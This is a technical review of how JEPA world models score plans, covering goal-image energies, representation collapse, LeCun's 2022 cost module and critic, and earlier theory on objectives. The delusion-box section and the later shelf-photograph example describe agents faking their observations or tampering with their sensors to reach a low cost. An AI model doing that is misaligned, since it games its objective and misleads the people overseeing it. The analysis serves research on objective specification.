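# Cost modules and goal-image energies in joint-embedding predictive world models

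## Background: planning with a learned model and a cost

A world model is a learned model that predicts how the state of the world changes, given an agent's actions. To plan, the agent tries out actions inside the model, scores each predicted result with a cost (a single number, lower for better results), and carries out the actions with the lowest cost. In 2022, Yann LeCun proposed an architecture of this kind whose cost has a hard-wired part and a trained part. Most robot planners that researchers have built since then use a simpler cost. A neural network turns the predicted result and a picture of the desired outcome into lists of numbers, and the cost measures how far apart the two lists are.

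Many trained agents have no separate cost module. A network that maps camera images straight to motor commands may behave as if it had a goal, but nobody can identify the part of it that represents that goal. A separate cost at least gives people a component to inspect. Inspecting it may not help much, though, because the difficulty of specifying what they want may have moved elsewhere, such as into the goal image or the encoder that turns images into numbers.

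### Encoder, predictor, cost, planner

In Push-T, a common benchmark in this field, a disc pushes a T-shaped block into a goal position. An encoder turns an image of the scene into a latent state, also called an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents an observed or predicted situation. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) uses 192 numbers per image. A predictor takes the current latent state and an action and returns the next latent state. It can predict further ahead by taking its own output as input. The cost turns a predicted latent state into one number. The planner proposes sequences of actions, runs them through the predictor and keeps the ones with low cost.

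Only the encoder receives pixels, so if its output omits a block's angle, no cost computed from that output can penalise a wrong angle.

### Training a JEPA, and how it collapses

Most of these planners use a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a model that learns to predict the embedding of missing or future data rather than the data itself. This saves effort because a JEPA can leave out details that a model predicting every pixel of a video has to get right. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the location of each blade of grass in a field.

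LeWorldModel is trained on recordings of images and the actions between them, with no labels and no record of which outcomes were good. The encoder maps two consecutive images to latent states z₁ and z₂. The predictor uses z₁ and the action to compute ẑ₂, an estimate of z₂. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the squared error ‖ẑ₂ − z₂‖².

The encoder and predictor can bring that error to zero by outputting the same list of numbers for every image. A model that predicts pixels can't do this because its targets are fixed, whereas here training changes both the prediction and its target. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) distinguishes complete collapse, where all inputs get nearly identical embeddings, from dimensional collapse, where the embeddings vary in only a few directions. Complete collapse makes the planner useless because the goal image and every predicted outcome have the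 same embedding, so every plan has a cost of zero and the planner has no basis for choosing among them.

Researchers who train the encoder themselves mainly use two methods to stop it from giving every input the same embedding. The older method uses a second network to produce the target embeddings. This network's weights are a slow moving average of the encoder's, and the prediction error does not directly update them, so training cannot simply move the predictions and targets together toward a constant. Assran and colleagues used this method to train V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video. The newer method uses a distribution regulariser, which adds a penalty to the training loss when a batch of embeddings departs from a prescribed spread-out shape. Constant embeddings therefore receive a large penalty. LeWorldModel uses a regulariser called SIGReg, which Balestriero and LeCun designed.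 It projects the embeddings onto many random lines and tests whether the values along each line follow a bell curve. A third option avoids the problem by freezing an already trained encoder and training only the predictor.

Neither remedy guarantees that collapse is avoided. Maes and colleagues note that the moving-average procedure generally does not minimise any well-defined objective, so it is hard to explain why it works. *Drive vs. Decay* (De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified linear JEPA and finds that embeddings grow away from the collapsed state when a driving term, which depends on the data and the predictor, exceeds a decay term. In this analysis, the moving average mainly sets the timescale.

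SIGReg does not always prevent collapse. Sun, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SADL*, trained LeWorldModel on four control tasks at once with ten random seeds. Without a regulariser, all ten runs collapsed. With SIGReg, five collapsed and the other five were degraded, and when they switched to a different implementation of the network's attention layers, none collapsed but all ten were degraded. They think this happens because the penalty acts on the output of a small extra network after the encoder. This network subtracts whatever all the embeddings in a batch have in common, so a large shared component can remain uncorrected in the encoder's output. When they constrained the encoder directly, all ten runs were normal, and planning success after one pass through the data was 65%, compared with 32% before. These were short runs in a harder setting than the original one, and Maes and colleagues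 report smooth training on Push-T, so five in ten is probably not a general failure rate. But Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, also find that SIGReg does not reach its target distribution in practice for image models.

An embedding can collapse partially, keeping some differences between situations and losing others. Any cost computed from that embedding cannot reflect the lost differences.

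### Energy

Papers on JEPAs often call the cost an energy, a term that comes from physics by way of energy-based models. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) describes these models as functions that give one number to each combination of inputs, low when the inputs fit together and high when they don't. For example, driving slowly fits with snow on the road, so that pair should get a low energy.

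An energy is an unnormalised score. A probability has to share out a total of one among all the possibilities, whereas an energy only has to put them in order. Where someone needs probabilities there is a standard conversion,

P(y | x) = exp(−βF(x, y)) / ∫ exp(−βF(x, y′)) dy′,

with F the energy and β a constant that sets how sharply low energies stand out. The denominator runs over every possible y, and for something like all possible next video frames nobody can compute it. A planner doesn't need it. It has to pick the best plan it can find, and adding ten to every energy would change nothing about the choice.

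A drawback of energies is that their units are arbitrary. Dawid and LeCun point out that this makes combining two separately trained energy models not straightforward. The same difficulty arises when adding a term for reaching the goal to a term for not hitting people, so the designer has to choose weights.

In a JEPA the word covers two quantities that are easy to confuse. During training, the energy is the prediction error: how badly the predicted embedding matches the one that actually followed. During planning, it is usually the goal-image energy, the distance between a predicted latent state and the embedding of a picture of the desired outcome:

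E(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖ẑ_T − z_goal‖.

Here ẑ_T is the latent state the predictor gives after the actions a₁ to a_T. Versions of this cost differ in how they measure distance and which predicted steps they include. Maes and colleagues square the distance. V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot planner Assran and colleagues built on V-JEPA 2, uses the sum of absolute differences. *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (Terver, Balestriero and colleagues, 2026) adds up the distance over all the predicted steps, not just the last, and reports 8% better planning in a two-room navigation task.

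### One round of planning

In model-predictive control, an old idea from control engineering, an agent plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first action or actions, then observes and plans again. The usual way to search for a plan here is the cross-entropy method, which samples action sequences, keeps the lowest-cost ones, and samples again around them.

As a toy example, suppose a cart runs along a rail. The encoder returns a single number, the cart's position in metres, and the predictor adds the action to that position. For simplicity, each plan is a single action. The cart is at 2 and the goal image shows it at 5, so the cost of a plan is the distance between the cart's predicted position and 5.

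The planner starts from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and draws five actions from it.

| Sampled action | Predicted state | Cost | Kept as elite |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | no |
| −0.4 | 1.6 | 3.4 | no |
| 0.6 | 2.6 | 2.4 | no |
| 1.8 | 3.8 | 1.2 | yes |
| 2.6 | 4.6 | 0.4 | yes |

It keeps the best two samples, the elite set, and fits a new bell curve to them. The new mean is (1.8 + 2.6) / 2 = 2.2 and the new standard deviation is 0.4. Five new samples from this curve might be 1.7, 2.0, 2.3, 2.5 and 2.9, with costs of 1.3, 1.0, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1. The last two become the new elite set, which moves the mean to 2.7 and reduces the standard deviation to 0.2.

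Suppose the planner stops there and commands the cart to move 2.7 metres forward. The predictor puts the cart at 4.7, but the wheels slip and it only reaches 4.3. The encoder returns 4.3 from the next camera image, and the planner starts over with 0.7 metres to go. The predictor still doesn't account for wheel slip, but planning again compensates for most of its error.

The search narrowed a little too early. Its spread shrank from 2 to 0.2 in two iterations, while the mean was still short of the best action, 3.0. Real planners draw many more samples, but they also search a much larger space. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the settings for DINO-WM, a world model that predicts in the embedding space of a frozen image encoder. A plan for Push-T consists of 50 numbers. The planner samples 300 plans, keeps 30 and repeats this 30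 times, for a total of 9,000 imagined futures per round of planning. It then carries out the whole plan before taking a new observation, for at most three rounds. V-JEPA 2-AC instead replans after every action.

The planner computes its own cost on predicted states, so it can score an action before anyone carries it out. This differs from a reward in reinforcement learning, which is a number the agent receives from its environment after acting and then learns from. When the planner's prediction is wrong, the score is wrong too, and there is no outside signal to reveal the error.

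### The specification problem and three tests

The specification problem is the difficulty of writing an objective whose optimum is what its designers want. For example, a house's control system can be given the clear objective of minimising the electricity bill, but meeting it would mean switching off the fridge. A better search makes the problem worse because it also finds low-cost options that the designers never thought of.

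A goal image saves writing an objective by hand, but a picture of a cup on a shelf also fixes the position of the robot's arm, the light, and everything else in the frame. A cost on the final state alone doesn't specify what the arm may knock over on the way. In Push-T, the benchmark requires both the block and the disc to reach their targets. Yin and colleagues looked at 34 failed attempts by one published planner and estimated from the videos that in 18 of them the block ended up close to its target but the disc did not, so the attempts failed even though they would have satisfied someone who only wanted the block moved.

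The embedding can also create a mismatch between latent distance and task success. *Supervise What Decides Success* (Hara and Suzuki, 2026) tested how precisely linear regression can recover the position of a robot's hand from the latent state, in a cube-stacking task where success required the hand to be within 2 cm of its goal. The typical error was between 2.1 and 4.0 cm across four encoders. A more flexible readout might do better, but the planner ranks plans only by latent distance, and the ordinary training of these models does not require that distance to reflect the 2 cm threshold.

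An objective is auditable, in the sense used from here on, if it passes three tests.

People should be able to say what the cost measures, which takes more than knowing its formula. In the rail example, they can interpret "distance from 5" because the latent state is a position in metres. If the latent state is 192 learned numbers instead, the formula is just as short, but its meaning depends on the encoder.

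For the cart, the cost is lowest at one point on a rail. In general, finding the lowest-cost states takes a deliberate search that includes strange states no designer had in mind, because a strong planner may reach them.

A natural way to test whether the cost drives behaviour is to change it, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the actions change as expected. Observing the agent's behaviour alone is weaker evidence, because behaviour also depends on the search and the predictor. Yin and colleagues measured how much the search contributes to failures. The two main models in their study take actions in blocks of five, but the standard planner samples all five independently, so their random variations largely cancel and the block as a whole explores little. When the researchers instead sampled one action per block and repeated it, keeping the models, costs and number of imagined futures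 the same, failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 attempts. At least 55% of the original failures (38% at the low end of their estimate) therefore came from the search rather than the cost.

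## Before 2022: goals defined over a model's states

A designer must define an agent's objective over either its observations or the states of its world model. Around 2011, a few theorists worked out how each choice affects an idealised agent. Roboticists faced a practical version of the choice, because a robot arm with a camera needs a cost that it can compute from images.

### The delusion box

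An agent that receives its objective through its sensors can score well by tampering with them. Ring and Orseau formalized this problem in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). Their agent has unlimited computing power. It considers every computable environment that fits its history and takes the action with the highest expected utility. (Utility is a cost with the sign reversed.) They placed a delusion box between the agent and its environment. The box is a function that turns the true observation into the one the agent receives, and the agent writes this function as part of its action.

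Suppose each observation includes a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent can program the box to return 1 every time. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would earn full reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). If r̄ is 0.5, the agent must be more than two-thirds sure that the box exists, and it can become more certain by experimenting.

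An agent with a goal does the same if it recognises success from its observations alone. In Ring and Orseau's setup, the value of reaching the goal halves with every step of delay. If the agent can fake the right observations in three steps but needs ten to actually reach the goal, faking is better once P exceeds 2⁻⁷, which is less than 1%. An agent that wants to predict its observations feeds itself a predictable sequence. Only an agent that wants to rule out hypotheses about its environment avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing from signals it has faked. Ring and Orseau call these results statements with arguments because most are not fully proved.

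A robot given a goal image succeeds by its own measure when its camera image matches the goal. If the goal is a tidy shelf, a photograph of one held close to the lens might match too. This gives the robot an incentive to hold up a photograph, but it would do so only if its search found that action and its predictor forecast the resulting view, which is unlikely for an arm that pushes blocks.

### Utility over a learned model

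In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposed a remedy based on how people care about things. In Hibbard's example, an owner can't see their dogs but believes they are in the kitchen, probably resting. The owner wants the dogs to be well, judges from a mental model that they are, and would gain nothing from a false view of them.

The agent computes its utility in two steps. It infers a model q of its environment from its history h of actions and observations. Then it works out how likely each history z of the model's internal states is, and averages a utility over them:

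u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z).

A fake observation does not change the world state the agent is trying to estimate. Because the history includes actions, the agent can also infer that it switched the box on and that its observations no longer carry information about the environment.

In one of Hibbard's two worked examples, the environment contains a true-or-false variable that takes a new random value every fourth step and otherwise stays the same. The agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it has guessed the next value correctly. If it keeps watching the variable, it is right on three steps out of four and on half of the remaining ones, for an average of 0.875. If it uses the box to replace its view with a fake signal, it loses track of the variable and averages 0.5, so it does not use the box. If the utility depended on the observation instead, the agent could make the box display its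 latest guess and score 1 every time.

This is an easy case because the agent's actions don't affect the variable, so the agent only has to know the world, and it needs accurate observations for that. The other example has the same feature, and Hibbard says that two examples do not prove the result for a broad class of agents. An agent with an accurate model of a deterministic environment also has no reason to keep observing, since it can predict everything that follows and would neither gain nor lose by blinding itself.

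*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) accepts that an agent has no incentive to falsify its observations if its utility depends only on the inner state of the environment. But an agent that is still learning which utility function to use may cheat in another way, by shifting the evidence towards a function that is easier to satisfy. This should be a greater concern for designs with a trained cost than for those with a fixed one.

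Hibbard's remedy requires the designer to write the utility function before the model exists. The designer supplies specifications, which may be text, images, sounds or tables of numbers, and an algorithm searches the learned model for matching structures. If the utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy, the algorithm has to find John Smith in the model and then his health. Hibbard assumes such algorithms are available and does not describe them. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps looking. A wrong match is probably worse, because the agent would pursue the wrong thing and nothing would reveal the error.

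The model also has to be accurate. Hibbard's short note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to use it as one, to show that a bad model causes failures much simpler than self-delusion.

A goal image is a specification in Hibbard's sense, and the encoder does the matching.

### Ontological crises

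*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a later restatement of the proposal, makes explicit that the environment model depends on the agent's whole history. The model can therefore change as the agent learns, and the states that the utility function refers to may disappear. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of states or things that a model contains. For example, an agent might have to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces its classical physics with quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms.

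An agent whose utility depends only on observations never has this problem, because its sensors stay the same. De Blanc rejects that option because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes people want, and the agent may manipulate it. Designers who instead define utility over the model's states get an objective that is harder to fake but can lose its meaning.

De Blanc's proposal is to translate. If U gives a utility to each old state, and φ assigns to each new state a probability distribution over old ones, then the agent can value a new state by the average of U under φ. To find φ, a program looks for two translations, φ from new states to old and φ⁻¹ from old to new, that let each model stand in for the other. For example, to predict the effect of moving right in the new model, the program translates the new state into old ones, moves right in the old model, and translates back.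 The result should be close to the new model's direct prediction:

T_new ≈ φ⁻¹ · T_old · φ,

where T is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should agree on what the agent will see. The program adjusts φ and φ⁻¹ to reduce the total mismatch over all actions.

In de Blanc's test, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. The table gives the best translation the program found, with rounded numbers. The last column applies the same translation to a goal de Blanc did not test.

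| New cell | Translates to old cell | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was old cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, half each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

With the original goal, the agent goes to the new right end, as most people would expect. The other goal, old cell 3, is harder to translate because that cell was both third from the left and second from the right. In the longer corridor these are different cells, and the translation gives more weight to the second from the right. If the designers had picked old cell 3 because of a socket three cells from the left-hand door, the agent would now go to the wrong place. Nothing in the two models could show which cell the designers intended, because the translation deliberately uses only the models' structure and ignores the states' labels.

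De Blanc acknowledges that the method is ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and it is too slow for large ones. Even in the corridor, the program sometimes got stuck on inferior translations, and the translation in the table was the best of ten runs. The method also requires the designers to have understood the old model well enough to assign utilities to its states by hand, which nobody can do for 192 learned numbers.

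LeCun's critics later raised the related objection that a fixed intrinsic cost must evaluate latent states whose meaning changes with training. A goal image avoids part of this problem because people can re-encode the same image with the new encoder. But distances to the goal in the new latent space may rank outcomes differently.

### Robots: from pixels to learned distances

The simplest cost for a robot with a camera compares a predicted image with a goal image, pixel by pixel. In *Visual Foresight*, Ebert, Finn and colleagues (2018) explain that this cost fails because the arm and its shadow cover far more pixels than a small object does, so the planner often moves the arm to its position in the goal image and ignores the object. In *Universal Planning Networks*, Srinivas, Jabri and colleagues (2018) note that a robot can usually succeed without matching every pixel.

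In *Deep Visual Foresight for Planning Robot Motion*, Finn and Levine (2016) defined goals by pixel positions instead of a goal image. A user picks a pixel on an object and a place where it should go. A video predictor trained on 50,000 pushing attempts by ten robot arms estimates where that pixel will move, and the cross-entropy method searches for the actions most likely to bring it to its target. In tests on objects not in the training data, the marked point started an average of 5.1 pixels from its target and ended 2.5 pixels away, a modest improvement over the best of three simple baselines, which ended 3.2 pixels away.

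This cost is easy to read, but it only works if the robot keeps track of the marked point. When the arm moved in front of the object, the system matched the marked point to part of the arm and planned to move the arm to the target. Hibbard's scheme carries the same risk that a clearly specified goal will be matched to the wrong thing. Ebert and colleagues therefore trained a second network to find the point again by aligning the current image with the starting image and a goal image. Success on 30 cm pushes rose from 20% to 66%, while success on 15 cm pushes was 83% with or without the new network.

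They also tried a cost that needs no marked points. A user supplies five pictures of success, and a classifier estimates the probability that a predicted image also shows success. The arm was in random positions in the training pictures, so the classifier could learn to ignore it. In 20 tasks such as placing one object to the left of another, the classifier worked much better than pixel distance. It also beat distance in the latent space of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Such tasks favour a classifier because the distance to a picture also depends on the objects' exact positions.

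Some researchers were planning by latent distance to a goal image years before 2022. *Embed to Control* (Watter, Springenberg and colleagues, 2015) encoded a picture of the goal and penalised both squared distance from that encoding and large control signals. In one task, an agent had to cross a plane with six round obstacles. The researchers encoded the obstacles in advance and added a penalty for coming near them, so the cost combined a goal term with a safety term.

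Watter and colleagues found that the latent space had to suit the dynamics. Their agent reached the goal from all five starting positions when they trained the encoder and a locally linear predictor together, but from none when they trained an autoencoder first and added a predictor afterwards, even though all the models reconstructed images well. They found that the autoencoders had missed the structure of the plane, which made latent distances largely useless as costs. This explanation is plausible, but the models with separately trained autoencoders were also far worse at predicting the next image, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the distance.

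In *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018) used latent distance as a reward for training a policy, a network that chooses actions directly. They reported that an ordinary autoencoder often gave no meaningful behaviour, whereas a variational autoencoder, which maps each image to a probability distribution, worked better. As the policy improved, it could reach situations that the encoder had never seen and might encode arbitrarily, so they kept training the encoder while the robot practised. The same pair of images could therefore receive a different reward later, which is a small-scale version of de Blanc's problem.

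Srinivas and colleagues point out that an encoder trained to reconstruct images may also drop things that matter to the task but are not visually prominent. Their network plans by adjusting its actions to reduce the latent distance to the goal. Training compares the plan with an expert's actions and changes the encoder and predictor so that reducing the distance leads to those actions. This ties the distance to the task but requires expert demonstrations.

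Tian, Nair and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Visual Planning with Self-Supervised Functional Distances*, argued that all such measures capture only visual similarity. They trained a network to estimate how many steps the robot would need to get from one image to another. The network learns a value Q by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a discount factor γ for each step of delay. In the ideal case Q = γ^d, where d is the number of steps needed after the next action, so d = log_γ Q. With γ = 0.9, a Q of 0.729 means three more steps after the next action.

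On a real robot, this planner closed a drawer in 7 of 10 attempts and opened it in 8 of 10. A visual-foresight planner that scored plans by pixel error never closed the drawer and opened it in 5 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts per task is a small sample, but the failure to close the drawer fits the known problem that the arm can move to its place in the goal image without closing the drawer. In simulated pushing tasks, Tian and colleagues kept the predictor and planner fixed and changed only the cost. Using the estimated number of steps as the cost gave more successes than using latent distance in a variational autoencoder, which is better evidence that the cost made the difference.

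They also plotted each cost for every position of an object, with the goal image fixed. Occlusion gave pixel error a false minimum far from the object's goal position. Such a plot is a simple but partial check of which states have the lowest cost.

Human judgement entered this cost through the training data. A network of this kind tends to rely too much on the arm's position, which is a strong clue to how far apart two images are. Tian and colleagues therefore picked many training pairs in which the arm was in nearly the same place but the objects probably were not. This made the planner better at handling objects but less precise at positioning the arm. Their selection in effect gave objects priority over the arm, although the cost function does not state that preference explicitly.

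### Open questions in 2022

By 2022, these roboticists had good reason to believe that pixel distance was a poor cost, and that a learned distance tied to the dynamics or the task during training could replace it. They had not found a general way to learn such a distance without demonstrations or carefully chosen training pairs. They judged their costs mainly by how often the robot reached ordinary goals, and seldom searched for strange states with a low cost.

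Hibbard gave a reason to think that defining utility over a model's inferred states removes the direct incentive to falsify observations. Neither Hibbard nor de Blanc had a practical method for finding the right structures in a large learned model or tracking them when the model changed.

Hibbard's argument also doesn't automatically cover a planner with a goal image. Hibbard's agent infers the state of the world from its whole history, including its own actions, so it can work out that it is looking at a fake. An encoder that receives only the current image lacks that history and may give a shelf and a good photograph of the shelf almost the same embedding.

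## 2022: LeCun's cost module and how it chooses actions

In June 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, posted the position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) on the review site OpenReview. It describes an agent that acts on built-in objectives instead of external rewards. Others had already published almost all of the ideas, and LeCun doesn't claim to have had them first. He presents the paper as a way to combine them into one design, and it reports no experiments.

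Like Hibbard's agent, LeCun's evaluates the states of a model instead of raw observations. A perception module encodes the current observation as a latent state. An actor proposes actions, a world model predicts their results, and a cost module scores those results. A short-term memory stores states and their costs. The sixth module, the configurator, adjusts the other five for the task at hand. LeCun assumes every module is differentiable, so the agent can calculate how a small change in one module's output would change the final cost.

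### An intrinsic cost and a critic

The cost of a latent state s is the sum of an intrinsic cost IC and a trainable cost TC, which LeCun also calls the critic:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = u₁·IC₁(s) + … + u_k·IC_k(s)

TC(s) = v₁·TC₁(s) + … + v_l·TC_l(s)

Each IC_i and TC_j is a separate submodule that stands for one drive or subgoal. The configurator sets the weights u and v and can change them from one moment to the next.

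The intrinsic cost measures immediate discomfort, and training never changes it. The critic estimates future intrinsic cost. LeCun compares the intrinsic cost to pain and hunger, and the critic to fear and elation, which anticipate an outcome.

Some of LeCun's examples of intrinsic terms are close to sensor readings, such as excessive force on the robot's body, dangerous heat or voltage, high power consumption, and a nearly empty battery. A legged robot might have a term that is low when it stands up. Meta AI's February 2022 preview of the paper, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, adds violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints. Social terms would lower the cost when the agent interacts with people, receives their praise or perceives their joy, and raise it when the agent perceives their pain. Terms for curiosity and for having an effect on the world would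 lead the agent into more varied situations, giving the world model more to learn from.

LeCun gives no formula for any of these terms, and some would be much harder to write than others. An engineer can set a force limit and make the cost rise when the force exceeds it. Nobody knows how to write a formula for joy in a nearby person, so that term would probably need a trained detector, which the designers would then freeze. What the term measures would still depend on the detector's training data. Hibbard's proposal had the same gap, since it assumed an algorithm that could find John Smith's health in a learned model.

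LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable to prevent "behavioral collapse" and an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviour. If learning could alter the intrinsic cost, the agent might end up with one that is easy to satisfy. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* raises the same worry about learned utility functions. The rule also excludes modification from outside, which protects the module against tampering but, taken literally, stops the designers from repairing a badly written term in a running agent. The rule freezes only the cost function, not the trained encoder that supplies its input.

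### Four ways to specify behaviour

LeCun lists four ways to specify what an agent does. Suppose a robot has to keep its hand away from a hot stove.

- Programmers can write the behaviour directly: if the hand comes within ten centimetres of the stove, pull it back.
- They can write an objective, such as a cost that rises with the temperature at the hand, and leave the agent to find actions that keep it low.
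- They can train a policy to copy an expert's movements.
- They can have the agent watch experts, infer what objective the experts seem to be pursuing, and store that objective as a submodule of the critic.

LeCun argues that giving an agent an objective is much simpler to engineer than designing its complete behaviour. He also argues that it is more robust, because the agent can find another way to meet the objective when conditions change. Both points are fair, but neither addresses the specification problem, since an objective that is easy to write can still be wrong.

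The fourth way puts something important in the critic, the trained half of the cost. Dawid and LeCun do too, writing that changes in the critic represent the influence of culture, norms and other people. Slides for an April 2022 talk, *A Path Towards Human-Level AI* (LeCun, 2022), list two functions for the critic: it predicts future values of the intrinsic cost, and it "implements subgoals".

These jobs differ because a forecast of future discomfort has a right answer, which the intrinsic cost determines, while a subgoal such as getting a nut onto a screw, or an objective the agent inferred from watching people, does not forecast discomfort. Much of what the agent pursues from day to day would therefore be in the trained critic. The hard-wired part would not be the agent's whole objective, and the critic would be more than a faster way of estimating it.

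### Mode-2: planning before acting

LeCun borrows the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, reactive thinking and slow deliberation. He calls the slow kind Mode-2, and one episode of it has seven steps.

1. Perception encodes the current observation as a latent state s[0], and the cost module computes and stores its cost.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the states s[1] to s[T] that would follow, in one version or several.
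4. The cost module scores the predicted states, and generally adds the scores up: F = C(s[1]) + … + C(s[T]).
5. The actor looks for a sequence with a lower total. This may take many rounds of steps 2 to 5.
6. The actor carries out the first action, or the first few, and the agent starts again from a new observation.
7. The memory stores the states and their costs, which the critic can later learn from.

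LeCun describes this as model-predictive control. The planners described earlier search by sampling plans and keeping the best. LeCun prefers to use gradients where possible. The actor calculates how the total cost would change if each action changed slightly, then adjusts all the actions to lower that cost. If the cost changes abruptly or the actions are discrete, the actor would need another kind of search.

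Dawid and LeCun say that the cost function is known because it is part of the agent and does not come from the environment. Yet LeCun also writes that Mode-2 differs from classical optimal control because the world model and the cost function are learned. The first statement is true of the intrinsic cost, which is hard-wired, and the second is true of the critic, which is trained. An auditor could read the code of a force limit in the intrinsic cost, but would need experiments to find out what the critic's outputs depend on.

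The future is usually uncertain, so the predictor can take an extra input that represents what can't be predicted, such as whether the driver ahead will turn left or right. The agent runs its prediction with several values of this input and gets a total cost for each, all for the same plan. LeCun suggests minimising the average of these totals, or a combination of their average and variance to reduce risk. The weight given to the variance is another choice that affects safety, and it is not part of either half of the cost.

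For long tasks, LeCun proposes planning at two or more levels. The upper level predicts in coarse steps and chooses a sequence of conditions for the lower level to meet. Cost modules at the lower level measure how far each predicted state is from meeting its condition. LeCun compares this to a servomechanism whose cost is the squared distance between the current state and a target. The goal-image energy is a cost of this kind. In the 2022 design's terms, a robot that plans only by distance to a goal image has one subgoal term and no intrinsic cost.

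In LeCun's sketch of a two-level plan, the lower level computes a cost only at its second and fourth steps, where the conditions apply. If the sketch is taken literally, the agent could put its hand in a flame at step 1 as long as it met the condition at step 2. The sketch is probably simplified, but a working version would have to apply the safety terms at every step of the lowest level.

### How the critic learns

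Meta AI listed the training of the critic among the things still to be defined. Four months later, LeCun described a simple procedure. Whenever the agent plans, the memory stores triplets of a time, a latent state and the intrinsic cost of that state: (τ, s_τ, IC(s_τ)). To train the critic, the agent retrieves an old state together with the intrinsic cost from δ steps later, and adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error

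‖IC(s_{τ+δ}) − TC(s_τ)‖².

Suppose the intrinsic cost was 0 at time 10 and 4 at time 15, and δ is 5. The critic receives the state from time 10, and its target is 4. If it outputs 1, the error is (4 − 1)² = 9, and training raises its output for states like that one.

A critic trained with a single fixed delay predicts only the cost at that delay, not the costs before or after it. If a burn at time 13 has stopped hurting by time 15, the target for time 10 is 0. LeCun mentions more complex targets, such as the expected sum of all future costs with later ones discounted, which is closer to what is usual in reinforcement learning.

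LeCun allows the memory to store states that the world model predicted during planning, as well as real ones. This would give the critic far more examples, including accidents that nobody would want to stage. But if the world model wrongly predicts that hot oil stays in a tilted pan, the memory records a low cost for tilting the pan, and the critic learns from that cost as if the oil had really stayed in. Designers would at least want to label predicted states and test the critic on real ones.

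Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, measured the error of a trained critic in TD-MPC2, which plans a few steps ahead with a learned model and uses the critic to estimate the value of everything after that. TD-MPC2 maximises reward, so overestimating value corresponds to underestimating cost in LeCun's design. The critic's estimates were 15% too high on a hopping robot with four controls and 2,159% too high on a running humanoid with 61 controls. Further training did not bring the humanoid estimates close to the true values.

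Lin and colleagues trace the error to a mismatch between the planner, which chooses the actions that produce the training data, and the separate learned policy whose performance the value network estimates. That policy tends towards states that the planner avoids, so the agent rarely visits them and its inflated values for them go uncorrected. In their toy example with two end states, an agent that starts on the left always reaches the better one and never tests its inflated value for the other. When it starts on the right, the inflated value leads it to the worse end state.

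LeCun's critic learns from the costs of states in memory, without a separate policy in between, so it might avoid this mismatch. It would still have little data on states that the agent avoids. Critics can also be too cautious. According to *Dream-MPC* (2026), TD-MPC2 trained without its planner significantly underestimates values and predicts nearly the same value for every episode. Excessive caution is less alarming than overconfidence, but a critic that gives every outcome the same score can't help the agent choose between them.

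### The configurator

LeCun gives two reasons for having a configurator. The agent has a single world model, and reusing it for every task saves hardware and lets what the agent learned in one task help with another. But with a single world model, the agent can plan only one complex task at a time.

LeCun writes that the configurator's most important function may be to set subgoals and configure the cost accordingly. It can do this simply by changing the weights u and v. LeCun also imagines a more flexible critic, a transformer that receives a description of the desired relationship, such as the nut being on the screw, and measures how far the predicted state is from it. He advises against such flexibility for the intrinsic cost because complex modulation could make the agent's basic drives, "including cost terms that implement safety guardrails", hard to control.

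How the configurator would learn any of this is an open question. LeCun lists it among the least understood aspects of the proposal, calls it the most mysterious of them, and does not specify how it would break a complex task into subgoals. Unlike the critic, the configurator has no target to learn from and no error to reduce. This is a serious gap in the objective as well as in the engineering, because the weights and subgoals it sets determine what the agent pursues at any moment.

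A later proposal hard-wires this part too. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) sketch a controller called System M, which reads a few summary signals, such as prediction error, uncertainty, energy level and pain. It then connects and disconnects the agent's other parts, and can give them targets or internal rewards. Its core is a fixed table of rules for when to explore, plan and act. In principle, such a table would be easier to inspect than a trained network.

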